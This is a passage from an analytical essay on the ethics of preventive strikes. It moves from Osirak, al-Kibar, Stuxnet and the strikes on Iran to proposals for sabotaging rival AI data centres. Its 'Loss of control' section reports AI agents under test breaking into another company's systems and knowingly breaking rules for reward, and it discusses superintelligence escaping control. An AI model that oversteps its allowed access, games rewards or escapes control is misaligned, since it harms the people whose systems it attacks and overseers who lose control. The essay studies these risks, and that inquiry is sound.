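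Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who argued that Iraq could cheat anyway. After the Iranian raid, Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months, saying the building was unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

France had also taken secret precautions. French officials told the Americans about technical measures that would make the fuel harder to use in a weapon, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints a National Security Archive history. It is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis. If nobody did, Israel had reason to fear a greater danger than actually existed, and its allies could have reduced that fear by sharing what they knew.

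### McMahan's case for the raid

McMahan defends the raid as legitimate prevention and compares it to the Paralysis Case, in which a diary records murderous plans. As evidence of Iraq's intentions, he cites an official Baghdad newspaper, which said after the Iranian raid that Iranians need not fear the reactor because it was "not intended to be used against Iran, but against the Zionist enemy". He also dismisses Iraq's claim that it wanted the reactor for electricity, because Iraq had vast oil reserves. He thinks Iraq's missile attacks on Israeli cities during the 1991 Gulf War, in which Israel was not fighting, showed that Israel's fear was rational.

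The newspaper's remark is the best of this evidence, though a government that wants only to deter an enemy may also say its weapon is meant for that enemy. The point about oil is weaker. *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025) reports that Iraq said the reactor was for research, and a country with plenty of oil might still want to train nuclear scientists. The missiles of 1991 support both sides. They show that Saddam was willing to attack Israeli civilians without provocation, but he used only conventional warheads even though he had chemical weapons by then, so he may have feared retaliation.

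The comparison with the diary is also loose, because the enemy in the Paralysis Case has chosen a victim, a time and a method. Iraq had a reactor that had never run and a leader who wanted a bomb, but Israel had no sign of a particular attack. The third ground of liability, intention alone, may fit Saddam better than planning does, but he was not at the reactor when Israel struck it.

### Eleven deaths

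On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s flew to the site through Jordanian and Saudi airspace. According to The Aviationist's *Operation Opera* (2017), each dropped two 2,000-pound bombs, and the attack took about two minutes.

McMahan's case relies partly on his statement that the raid caused no casualties, but most histories contradict it. Shafaq News and Fields report that ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian died, and The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) says at least ten soldiers died. The cause of the soldiers' deaths is uncertain. The Aviationist reports that Iraqi gunners accidentally hit one of their own positions while firing at the last Israeli jet.

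McMahan's account comes from a doctoral dissertation by David Mellow, which relied mainly on *New York Times* reports from the days after the raid. Early reports of deaths at a guarded site in a country at war are unreliable. Even Israel soon stopped claiming that the raid had killed no one. In Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor June 7 1981*, the Israelis say that no more than three people died, one of them a French technician.

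Attacking on a Sunday protected the French engineers better than the Iraqis, most of whom had Fridays off. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, claimed that the French staff had arranged to meet elsewhere that day and begged their colleague to join them. If so, some of them may have known about the raid beforehand. Reiter repeats the story but notes that other people from the programme and weapons inspectors have accused Hamza of lying or exaggerating.

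The Frenchman's death is the clearest problem for McMahan's argument. He was a technician helping to build a research reactor under an inspected contract. He was not responsible for any threat to Israel, so he was not liable to be killed, and Israel needed a lesser-evil justification for putting him at risk.

The soldiers are a harder case. Iraq had invaded Iran nine months earlier, and the soldiers were presumably guarding the site against Iranian aircraft. Even if the invasion made them liable to attack by Iran, it did not make them liable to be killed to prevent a future attack on Israel. On McMahan's account, they would be liable only if they shared responsibility for a wrong connected with that aim, and an anti-aircraft crew may have known nothing about the reactor's purpose. If Iraqi gunners killed their own comrades by mistake, Israel is less directly responsible for the deaths, but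 it could easily have foreseen that the gunners would open fire.

McMahan's verdict on the Osirak raid could still be right even though the raid killed eleven people. If the raid removed even a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack that would have killed 100,000 people, it prevented 1,000 expected deaths. But because people died, his verdict now depends on how dangerous the reactor was and whether destroying it made Israel safer.

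The first of these also matters in McMahan's own theory. He says that a preventive attack is "objectively unjust" if the target did not pose the kind of threat the attacker perceived. In that case, Israel might be excused for a reasonable mistake, but it would not have had a just cause.

### Condemnation and later praise

Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq was about to develop a nuclear weapons capability. Twelve days after the raid, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter". The Council also said Iraq should be compensated, and it called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel, and in November the General Assembly called the raid a premeditated act of aggression.

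The Council's attention to Israel's own programme raises the question of whether the strike passes McMahan's consistency test. Israel had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a covert nuclear weapons programme, and its leaders would never have accepted that Iraq could justifiably bomb the Israeli reactor at Dimona. To pass the test, Israel had to argue that Iraq would use a bomb for aggression while Israel would keep one for defence. That may have been true, but it is a claim about intentions, and neither government could prove its own.

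The practical consequences for Israel were small. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid*, President Reagan approved a strategy of harsh condemnation and limited punishment. The United States suspended F-16 deliveries but resumed them within a few months. Many people believed that Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, had chosen the date partly to impress voters, and his party won an election three weeks later. An electoral motive would count against Israel's right intention, but a mixed motive is hard to prove and wouldn't by itself show that the danger was imaginary.

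American opinion later changed. After the Gulf War Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier, and Bill Clinton eventually called the raid "a really good thing". People who praised the raid mostly assumed that Saddam would otherwise have had a bomb by 1991. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, opinion has since begun to shift back.

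### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Reiter thinks it did not. In September 1981 Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, imprisoned since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israeli aggression. By Reiter's figures, the programme then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while Iraqi scientists worked elsewhere in secret. The KGB taught them how to disguise and disperse buildings.

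After losing its reactor, Iraq turned from plutonium to enriched uranium. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and planned to build 1,000 more. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq could have had enough for two by 1995. The Gulf War, which began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, ended these plans.

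Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's case the best-argued on the other side. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder technical route, and that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because enriching uranium proved so difficult. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumes the reactor could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times even the Israeli estimate. He also argues that inspectors would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried to make that much, and that Iraqi scientists still had not solved several bomb-design problems by 1991, which would also have delayed a plutonium bomb.

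Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts part of each account. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists who had worked on the programme, she concludes that the raid made the technical route slower and more difficult, as Tamsett says, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. She describes Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapons capability as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields). A decade after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, despite gross inefficiency.

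Her evidence is limited because scientists who worked for Saddam have reasons to describe their early research as innocent. Arms Control Wonk (2005) reports their agreement that Osirak was not part of a secret weapons programme. But Hamza, though unreliable, wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, and Reiter himself believes that Iraq planned to make plutonium in the reactor. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a dictator can want a bomb, and even order one, years before anyone has an organised plan to build it.

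The programme grew after 1981, but Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which gave Saddam another reason to want nuclear weapons, so the growth alone doesn't prove that the raid caused it. Saddam's conversation with Jafar is better evidence, because in it he gave the raid as his reason. Israel could have foreseen this response. A government that thinks a rival wants a bomb badly enough to use it should expect that rival to want one at least as badly after an attack.

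If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel gained time but made its enemy more determined. That might have been worthwhile if Israel had used the time to get a lasting agreement, but it had no plan to do so. It also could not have counted on Saddam invading Kuwait and bringing an American-led army into Iraq. Fields thinks that without the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq might well have had a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-to-late 1990s.

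### The wider record

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in her policy brief that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. Results are more mixed for a state that is still learning to produce its own fuel. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade its undecided leaders to build a bomb.

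This is plausible, but she offers it only as a hypothesis, and her main case doesn't fit it well. Iraq had no organised weapons programme in 1981 and depended on France for its reactor, so her hypothesis suggests that an attack would probably have discouraged it. Instead, Iraq spent billions of dollars on a new programme. It had oil money and a ruler with a grudge, which may have mattered more than its technical progress.

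More cases would help. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Matthew Fuhrmann surveys occasions when states bombed nuclear facilities and occasions when they only considered it. This is better than studying only attacks, because it includes governments that were afraid but held back. The United States, for example, considered attacking China's programme during the Cold War and decided against it. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war, though one such case doesn't show that restraint is always safe.

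Programmes that states attacked are also hard to compare with those they left alone, because the two groups may have differed before any attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), a statistical study of programmes up to 2000, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had recently fought the other state, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies. Those features might also make a government more determined to get the bomb. Suppose that six of ten attacked programmes later speed up, compared with three of ten that nobody attacked. The attacks may have caused the difference, or the attackers may have picked the most determined governments. There have been too few precise strikes for statistics to do much to separate these explanations.

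### Two attacks without a war

Israel's next raid on a reactor, in September 2007, turned out better for Israel. Its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, that Israel and the United States believed was a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to order an American strike. American intelligence officials later said they were confident it was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, partly because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. Reports that North Korean workers died in the raid remain unconfirmed.

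Syria denied that it had been building a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. Israel said nothing officially until 2018. Its silence probably helped prevent retaliation, because Syria could deny the loss and so had no need to avenge it. But the silence also let Israel avoid defending its evidence, and a review of the kind Buchanan and Keohane propose would have ended that silence.

Syria is not known to have built another reactor. This fits the hypothesis that early attacks can discourage a state, but the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very hard anyway. Islamic State later seized the region around al-Kibar, as supporters of the raid often point out, and they are right that a reactor there would have been frightening in the group's hands. But nobody predicted this in 2007, so it can't have been part of Israel's justification.

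Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant, without an air strike. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. (Braut-Hegghammer's brief places the centrifuges at Bushehr, which is a power station.) Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, and nobody is known to have died.

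Stuxnet is about as close as any real operation has come to sabotage that hurts no one. There were no deaths of guards or cleaners to justify, though Iran could complain that the operation violated its sovereignty and damaged its property. But the software spread to many thousands of computers elsewhere, so its makers did not fully control it. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. If the sabotage delayed Iran by only a few months, its best defence is that it did little harm and left time for talks. Iran did agree in 2015 to limits on enrichment and to intrusive inspections, but it was also under pressure from economic sanctions, so we can't credit the agreement to the sabotage.

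### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018, while the IAEA, as Fields notes, was still certifying Iran's compliance. Iran later exceeded the agreement's limits. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. But American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not believe Iran was building a weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations.

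Israel attacked the next day, when Iran and the United States had another round of talks scheduled. It bombed nuclear and military sites and killed nuclear scientists and senior commanders. On 22 June American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and cruise missiles hit a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. The Iranian government counted more than 1,000 dead in Iran, and about thirty people died in Israel.

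In this operation, the United States joined a war that Israel had begun nine days earlier, and the American bombers depended on what Israel had already done to Iran's air defences. The American part looks like limited force because it took one night and aimed at a few buildings, but counting only the deaths from that night would be misleading.

Estimates of the damage differed from the start. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, made with low confidence, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. The director of the CIA then said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

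These estimates are less contradictory than they sound, because rebuilding a large underground plant might take years, whereas building a small secret one with a few hundred centrifuges might take months. The timing also depended on whether Iran could still reach its enriched uranium, which needed relatively little further work. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, so outsiders then knew less about the programme than they had before the strikes. Braut-Hegghammer had warned about this in 2011. She also wrote that Iran could already produce material for a bomb but its leaders had not agreed to build one, and that an attack could push them into going ahead.

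The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Few lawyers think that a state may bomb another merely because the other might acquire a weapon and might then use it. A better argument for the strikes was that Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. If those attacks were part of a conflict that had never ended, Israel was not the first to use force in June 2025. Critics could reply that the exchanges had stopped eight months earlier, that Iran had presented its missile attacks as retaliation for Israeli ones, and that destroying centrifuges does little to stop conventional missiles.

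If Iran's missile attacks gave Israel an independent just cause, Hurka would let Israel pursue disarmament as a further aim, but McMahan would first ask how those attacks were connected to a nuclear threat. He could find a connection, since a government that has fired missiles at a city has given some evidence of how it might use a worse weapon. He could also treat a breach of inspection duties as a present offence, as he does with the weapons Iraq was supposed to have in 2003. Neither argument would make the technicians, or the people living near the scientists, liable to be killed.

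### From the strikes to a war

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the earlier strikes, the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran. The strikes may have led to the war, but the short gap between them is not enough to show that.

The strikes may have made another war more likely. They left Iran with enriched uranium that inspectors could no longer see, which gave its enemies a new reason to worry. Iran's restrained response, an attack on one base, may also have led American leaders to think another war would carry little risk. And a government that has declared a problem solved by force may find it easier to use force again when the problem returns.

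However, the same fear and hostility could have produced both attacks without the first causing the second. The strikes may even have postponed a war that would otherwise have come in 2025. We can't settle this, because nobody can observe what the two governments would have done if Iran's plants had still been running under inspection. Officials' stated aims for the war suggest at most a partial link, since they spoke of changing Iran's regime as well as stopping it from getting a bomb, and supporters of regime change had wanted it long before June 2025.

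The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by one to two years, so the delay would have lasted until at least the summer of 2026. The war began before then. Either the strikes had achieved less than the Pentagon said, Iran had recovered much faster than expected, or the nuclear danger in February was less urgent than supporters of the war suggested.

The escalation condition concerns what a government could foresee when it decided to strike, so it does not require proof that one attack caused the other. In June 2025 the attackers could foresee that Iran might rebuild in secret and that they would then face the same choice under worse conditions. They should have counted that risk along with the deaths of those twelve days.

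### Rodin on the war of 2026

Supporters of the war can appeal to Iran's behaviour as well as its technology. In Gildea's *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence*, a podcast interview about the war, David Rodin states their argument before rejecting it. Iranian leaders call the United States the Great Satan and talk of destroying it, and Iran has enriched uranium far enough to suggest that it wants a weapon. On this argument, declaring an intention to attack while actively preparing to do so looks like a conspiracy, which Iran has already engaged in. This is close to McMahan's second ground of liability.

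Rodin answers with what he calls the conspiracy paradox:

1. Suppose that declaring an intention to attack, and preparing to do so, is a wrong that triggers the victim's right of self-defence.
2. A state with a doctrine of preventive war declares that it will attack certain rivals in future, and its armed forces make plans for doing so.
3. That state is therefore committing the same wrong, and its rivals may attack it first.
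4. But if they may attack it, their own preparations are justified, and its reason for attacking them disappears.

McMahan would say that the two plans differ because one side is planning aggression and the other is planning to stop it, since on his account only unjust threats create liability. Rodin thinks this reply fails when two states have feared each other for decades, because each interprets the other's precautions as preparations for attack, and it is very hard to find the moment when one of them upset the balance. He therefore wants a "triggering action" that is itself wrongful and observable, such as drawing a knife in an alley.

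The paradox is strongest against a general doctrine like the American strategy of 2002, which rests on the rival's capabilities and hostile words. It is weaker against a specific claim backed by specific evidence. If one government had adopted a plan to destroy a city and the other had only planned to prevent this, the paradox would not arise, because the first plan would be wrong whatever the second state did. When Rodin demands an observable trigger, he is asking for evidence of this kind, which he says doesn't exist in Iran's case. He would accept evidence that Iran had nuclear weapons, or was very close to having them, and was very likely to try to use them.

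Rodin does not require the harm to be imminent. If someone has started a machine that will kill you in a year, he agrees that you may stop it now. The Osirak raid would still fail his test, because building a reactor under inspection was not in itself a wrong against Israel, whatever Saddam hoped to do with it.

In the same episode Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, gives a reason for being less strict about preventive war. She once thought permitting it was a bad idea, but she argues that individuals can now do damage that only states could do before, and that they will attack without warning. Her argument works well for terrorists with no territory or government to deter, but less well for Iran, which has both, unless there is evidence that Iran would give such people a weapon.

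Rodin also thinks the war was unnecessary. He says that preventing an Iranian bomb is a legitimate aim, but that the 2015 agreement already limited enrichment and let inspectors in. A critic could answer that the agreement no longer existed by 2026, and that necessity depends on the options available at the time. The critic could add that Israel was never a party to the agreement, and that Israelis should not have to go undefended because an American president gave it up. These points have some force, but they don't show that a new agreement was impossible, and a government that has abandoned a working agreement has to do more than others to show that it has tried to replace it.

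Rodin thinks Iran had given some cause for force. It has sponsored attacks on Israel and sometimes on American troops in the region, and he says most just war theorists would accept necessary and proportionate action to stop them. Such a cause might justify destroying a rocket launcher or a shipment of weapons to an armed group, but it is much harder to see how it could justify a war to replace the government.

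## Proposals to use force against AI programmes

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed their nuclear sites. The United States and China, which lead AI development, both have nuclear arsenals. Since 2023, several writers have discussed whether a state might sabotage or bomb the data centres where a rival trains its AI systems. They worry that the coming years may bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of it.

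### What the proposals say

The best-known proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his March 2023 *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he expected that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He therefore called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exemption for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. He even accepted some risk of nuclear war. He recommended force only to enforce a ban that the attackers would also have to obey.

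In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They predict that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects" rather than let a rival gain a large lead or lose control of its AI. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying, which is not force, and moves through secret sabotage and open cyberattacks to missiles, though they think physical attacks on data centres are "likely unnecessary".

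Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they advocate attacks. The denial is fair as far as bombing goes, but it is harder to accept for cyberattacks, because they do more than predict them. They advise states to get better at sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, to make sure that everyone knows they are ready to do it, and to agree not to fortify their own data centres. In effect, the paper recommends a credible threat, which a state can make only if it is prepared to carry it out.

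In November 2025, a team at Yudkowsky's institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. If a state continued to pursue superintelligence, the coalition would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then turn to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Article XII, on "protective actions", would give standing permission for military strikes as a last resort, but the draft does not recommend any particular strike.

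The newest proposal is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its summary recommends that American officials rehearse deciding whether and how to intervene before China reaches AGI. The summary does not mention strikes. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Stokes suggested bombing, but the words it attributes to him only rank the options. Sabotage and cyberattack come first, and missiles and bombs are the "final option", with the greatest risk of escalation. This is contingency planning rather than a call for a strike. Still, planning can make a strike more likely, because a government that has already picked its targets has one less reason to hesitate.

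The proposals give two different reasons for using force, and Hendrycks and colleagues use both. A rival might build a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or it might build one that nobody can control. Either could be a disaster for the neighbours, but the people responsible would have intended the harm only in the first case.

### A rival's bid for power

A successful bid would create what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly. One state's AI would design weapons that neutralised its rivals' nuclear deterrents and left them at its mercy. It might learn to track every submarine, for example, or build a missile defence that could stop every warhead.

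A state that used such power to conquer or extort would commit a wrong serious enough to meet any of the standards of just cause discussed so far, but merely gaining the power may not be a wrong. Suppose that a rival's AI designs a perfect missile shield. We would lose the ability to destroy the rival's cities, but the shield would harm nobody, and it is doubtful that we have a right to keep other people's cities within reach of our missiles. The shield might embolden the rival's leaders to attack us later with ordinary forces. The wrong would then be the attack, and to justify acting early we would need evidence that they planned or intended it.

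Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". European governments once used much the same terms to defend wars they fought to preserve the balance of power. Walzer rejects those wars in *Just and Unjust Wars* because a neighbour's growing strength is not by itself a threat to anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues may well be right about how superpowers behave, but a refusal to accept a disadvantage does not by itself give a state just cause to use force, since superpowers might also refuse to accept a large disadvantage in shipbuilding.

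The people in the data centre are also harder to hold responsible than the designers of a bomb. A model that can find weaknesses in a foreign power grid can also find weaknesses in the domestic grid so that engineers can repair them. A researcher who improves the model may believe, perhaps correctly, that he is doing ordinary commercial work. If the rival's leaders have secretly decided to use it for conquest, McMahan's account would make them liable, along with any researchers who knew, but it would give the attacker very little justification for harming the electricians.

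Evidence is a further problem, because the attacker has to be right about several predictions. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival's programme will produce AGI, a 40 per cent chance that AGI would then bring military dominance, and a 30 per cent chance that the rival's leaders would use that dominance for aggression. The chance of such aggression is then 6 per cent. The second figure is especially uncertain. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into useful and affordable capabilities, and sometimes could not. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise finds that the advantage of being first is easy to overstate, since armies adapt to their enemies and decisive victories over great powers are hard to win even with perfect intelligence.

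In a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the American research institute RAND expects preventive attacks to be most likely when a state foresees a large shift of power towards a hostile rival and believes that force is a cost-effective way to stop it. Those beliefs could be wrong, and a government that greatly overestimated AGI could start a war to prevent an advantage that its rival would never have gained.

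An American strike to prevent a rival's bid for AI dominance would fail McMahan's consistency test badly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If a bid for AI dominance is a just cause for force, China already has better evidence of such a bid than the United States does. A state that bombed its rival's data centres while expanding its own would also be making the kind of bid it claimed to be preventing.

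Hendrycks and colleagues do better on this test than most advocates of prevention, because they accept for their own country the rule they expect other countries to live under. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because China would have reason to attack it, and they want American data centres to stay as vulnerable as Chinese ones. Applying the rule to both sides makes it fair, but it is still a bad rule, because it lets each state sabotage the other for getting ahead, even though the other has wronged no one.

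### Loss of control

The other danger, loss of control, does not depend on anyone's ambition. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. If this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. They think a state that pursued it at full speed would probably lose control of the result. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, perhaps by taking resources they need to live.

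An AI programme that risks loss of control resembles the laboratory with the old ventilation, whose managers might be liable, at least to the loss of their machines, if the risk they imposed was wrongful. Loss of control is in some ways a better cause for force than a bid for power. It would harm people everywhere, including the citizens of the state that caused it, and peaceful intentions do not give a government the right to impose such a danger.

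Researchers disagree about how large the danger is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperformed people at every task. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's more cautious conclusion, also from 2023, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human existence or that it is no threat at all. Engineers can estimate the chance of a leak from old ventilation by looking at other laboratories, but no superintelligence has existed, so the estimates for AI rest on argument, the behaviour of weaker systems and expert opinion.

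If a one-in-ten chance of extinction were even roughly right, imposing the risk would plainly be wrongful. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of this at three in a million, and they think we should stay near that figure. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-ten chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, compared with 24,000 at Compton's limit.

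But this is a problem for a state that wants to strike, because its own programme probably exceeds Compton's limit too. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. Breaking rules in this way is still far from causing human extinction. But if a rival's failure to control its AI gives a state cause to use force, the clearest public example of such a failure so far comes from an American company. TechRadar makes a similar point against American hawks.

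Hypocrisy alone does not make a strike wrong. A drunk driver may still force another drunk driver off the road if that is the only way to save a child. If bombing the rival's data centre would make extinction less likely, people in every other country would benefit, even if the attacker had a similar programme of its own. The more serious objection is that the strike may not reduce the danger at all. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that an American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both the United States and China.

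Suppose states A and B are racing to build superintelligence, each is equally likely to finish first, and the winner may lose control of it. Because A is careless, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. A now permanently destroys B's programme and continues its own.

| B's chance of losing control | Risk to the world before the strike | Risk after the strike | Change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
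| 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 2.5 points worse |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | none |
| 15% | 12.5% | 10% | 2.5 points better |

So A has a case for striking only if B is more careless than A. A will nearly always believe that B is, but will rarely know. In the last row the strike prevents 200 million expected deaths, but a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people would cancel that benefit. The calculation also favours A by assuming that the strike works permanently and that A is no less careful afterwards.

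A halt by both states would remove the danger from this race for as long as it lasted. If A halted alone, B would finish first, and the risk in the last row would rise to 15 per cent, which is a good reason not to simply tell A to stop. But A should still offer to stop if B does, and a government that has never made that offer cannot say that force is its last resort. The proposals by Yudkowsky and by Scher and colleagues meet this requirement, because the states enforcing the bans would already have given up the same work.

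### Self-defence or coercion

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, defended MAIM against its critics later in 2025. They regard sabotage of a destabilising project as self-defence. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND regard such sabotage as unilateral coercion. The disagreement is partly about how closely MAIM resembles the nuclear deterrence it is named after.

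Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, so its enemy gives up only an attack it had no right to make. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before any attack, and its rival has to give up a line of research. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that the threat of sabotage gives a state "leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". Such leverage is coercion in the ordinary sense of the word.

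Coercion can be justified when it defends other people, as when the police tell a man to put down his gun. Whether sabotage counts as defence therefore depends on whether the rival is already wronging somebody. RAND's description fits a campaign to stop a competitor from getting ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja have the better argument if the rival has refused a mutual halt and is about to start an uncontrolled intelligence recursion, because it would be exposing everyone to a danger that nobody had accepted.

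If both superpowers publicly accepted that each could disable the other's most dangerous projects, neither government could complain when it happened. But Hendrycks and colleagues require only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". Recognising a threat is not consenting to it, just as a shopkeeper who knows that the local gang will burn down his shop has not agreed to the fire. Even a formal agreement between governments would not mean that the technicians had consented to a missile strike.

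Training runs sometimes fail for no obvious reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this gives cover for secret sabotage. But a rival that blames its own software does not learn that anyone objects to its project, so it has no reason to change course. A more suspicious rival may mistake an ordinary bug for an attack and retaliate. Secrecy also rules out the review after the event that Buchanan and Keohane wanted. This kind of sabotage can plausibly be called harmless, since spoiling a computation kills nobody directly, but it is less clear what it would achieve beyond delay. It could add to the danger if engineers unknowingly used a model that a foreign agency had corrupted.

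### States that never signed

The draft treaty would replace one government's judgement with a common rule. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also ban any group of more than 16 advanced chips outside a monitored building. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips cost about $500,000.

A state that signed the agreement and then secretly built a large cluster would already be committing an offence. The other members would have relied on its promise and stopped their own work. On McMahan's account, Iraq would also have been committing an offence if it had kept its banned weapons.

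Under general law, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Yet the draft treaty's nonproliferation measures are mainly concerned with states outside the coalition. This is understandable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up with them within a couple of years. Because these states have not consented, Article XII appeals to self-defence, on the ground that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

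If that ground is sound, the coalition would have a just cause with or without a treaty. A treaty alone could not supply one, however many states signed it, just as ten householders cannot make it permissible to break into an eleventh house by signing an agreement that says so.

A treaty could improve the case in other ways. Its members would pass the consistency test, because they would be obeying the rule they enforced. It would show that a less violent alternative was open to the outsider, especially if the coalition offered access to existing AI in return for joining, as Scher and colleagues suggest. It would also replace one frightened government's estimate with evidence that several governments had examined. A coalition that included the United States and China would have a fair chance of getting the Security Council to authorise force, though Russia, Britain and France could each block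 it. The Council's decisions bind every member of the United Nations, so the coalition should go to the Council first.

Exceeding the proposed limits is poor evidence of a grave wrong. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous, and they deliberately set their figures low. They estimate that a Chinese company used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025, which is four times the proposed limit. A small country that trained a similar model for its schools would break the rule by doing only what companies elsewhere had already done safely. Exceeding such a low limit is a reasonable ground for an inspection, but not for a military strike.

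The ban on research is even harder to enforce militarily. AI developers learn to do more with the same computing power, historically by a factor of three each year, according to Scher and colleagues. After five years at that rate, a run of about 4 × 10^21 operations could do what once took 10^24, and the smaller run would fall below even the coalition's threshold for monitoring. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Missiles can't destroy ideas, so a state determined to stop a foreign research programme might attack the researchers, as Israel did in Iran. But someone who publishes a more efficient algorithm has done very little to become liable to be killed.

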